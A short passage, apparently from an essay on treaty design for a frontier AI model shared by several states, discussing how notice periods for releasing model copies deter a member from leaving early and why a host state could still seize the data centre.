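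A might also leave early, filing its charge and taking its older copy before anyone has tested the accusation. The members can discourage this by releasing copies only 120 days after a state gives notice, because the procedure takes 96 days. That would delay an honest member by four months, but it would stop any state from using an accusation to leave quickly with the model.

A notice period can't stop a state with the machines on its territory. If A hosts the data centre, its police can lock out B's and C's engineers on the day it decides to leave. B and C would then have only the logs and older checkpoints they had stored elsewhere.
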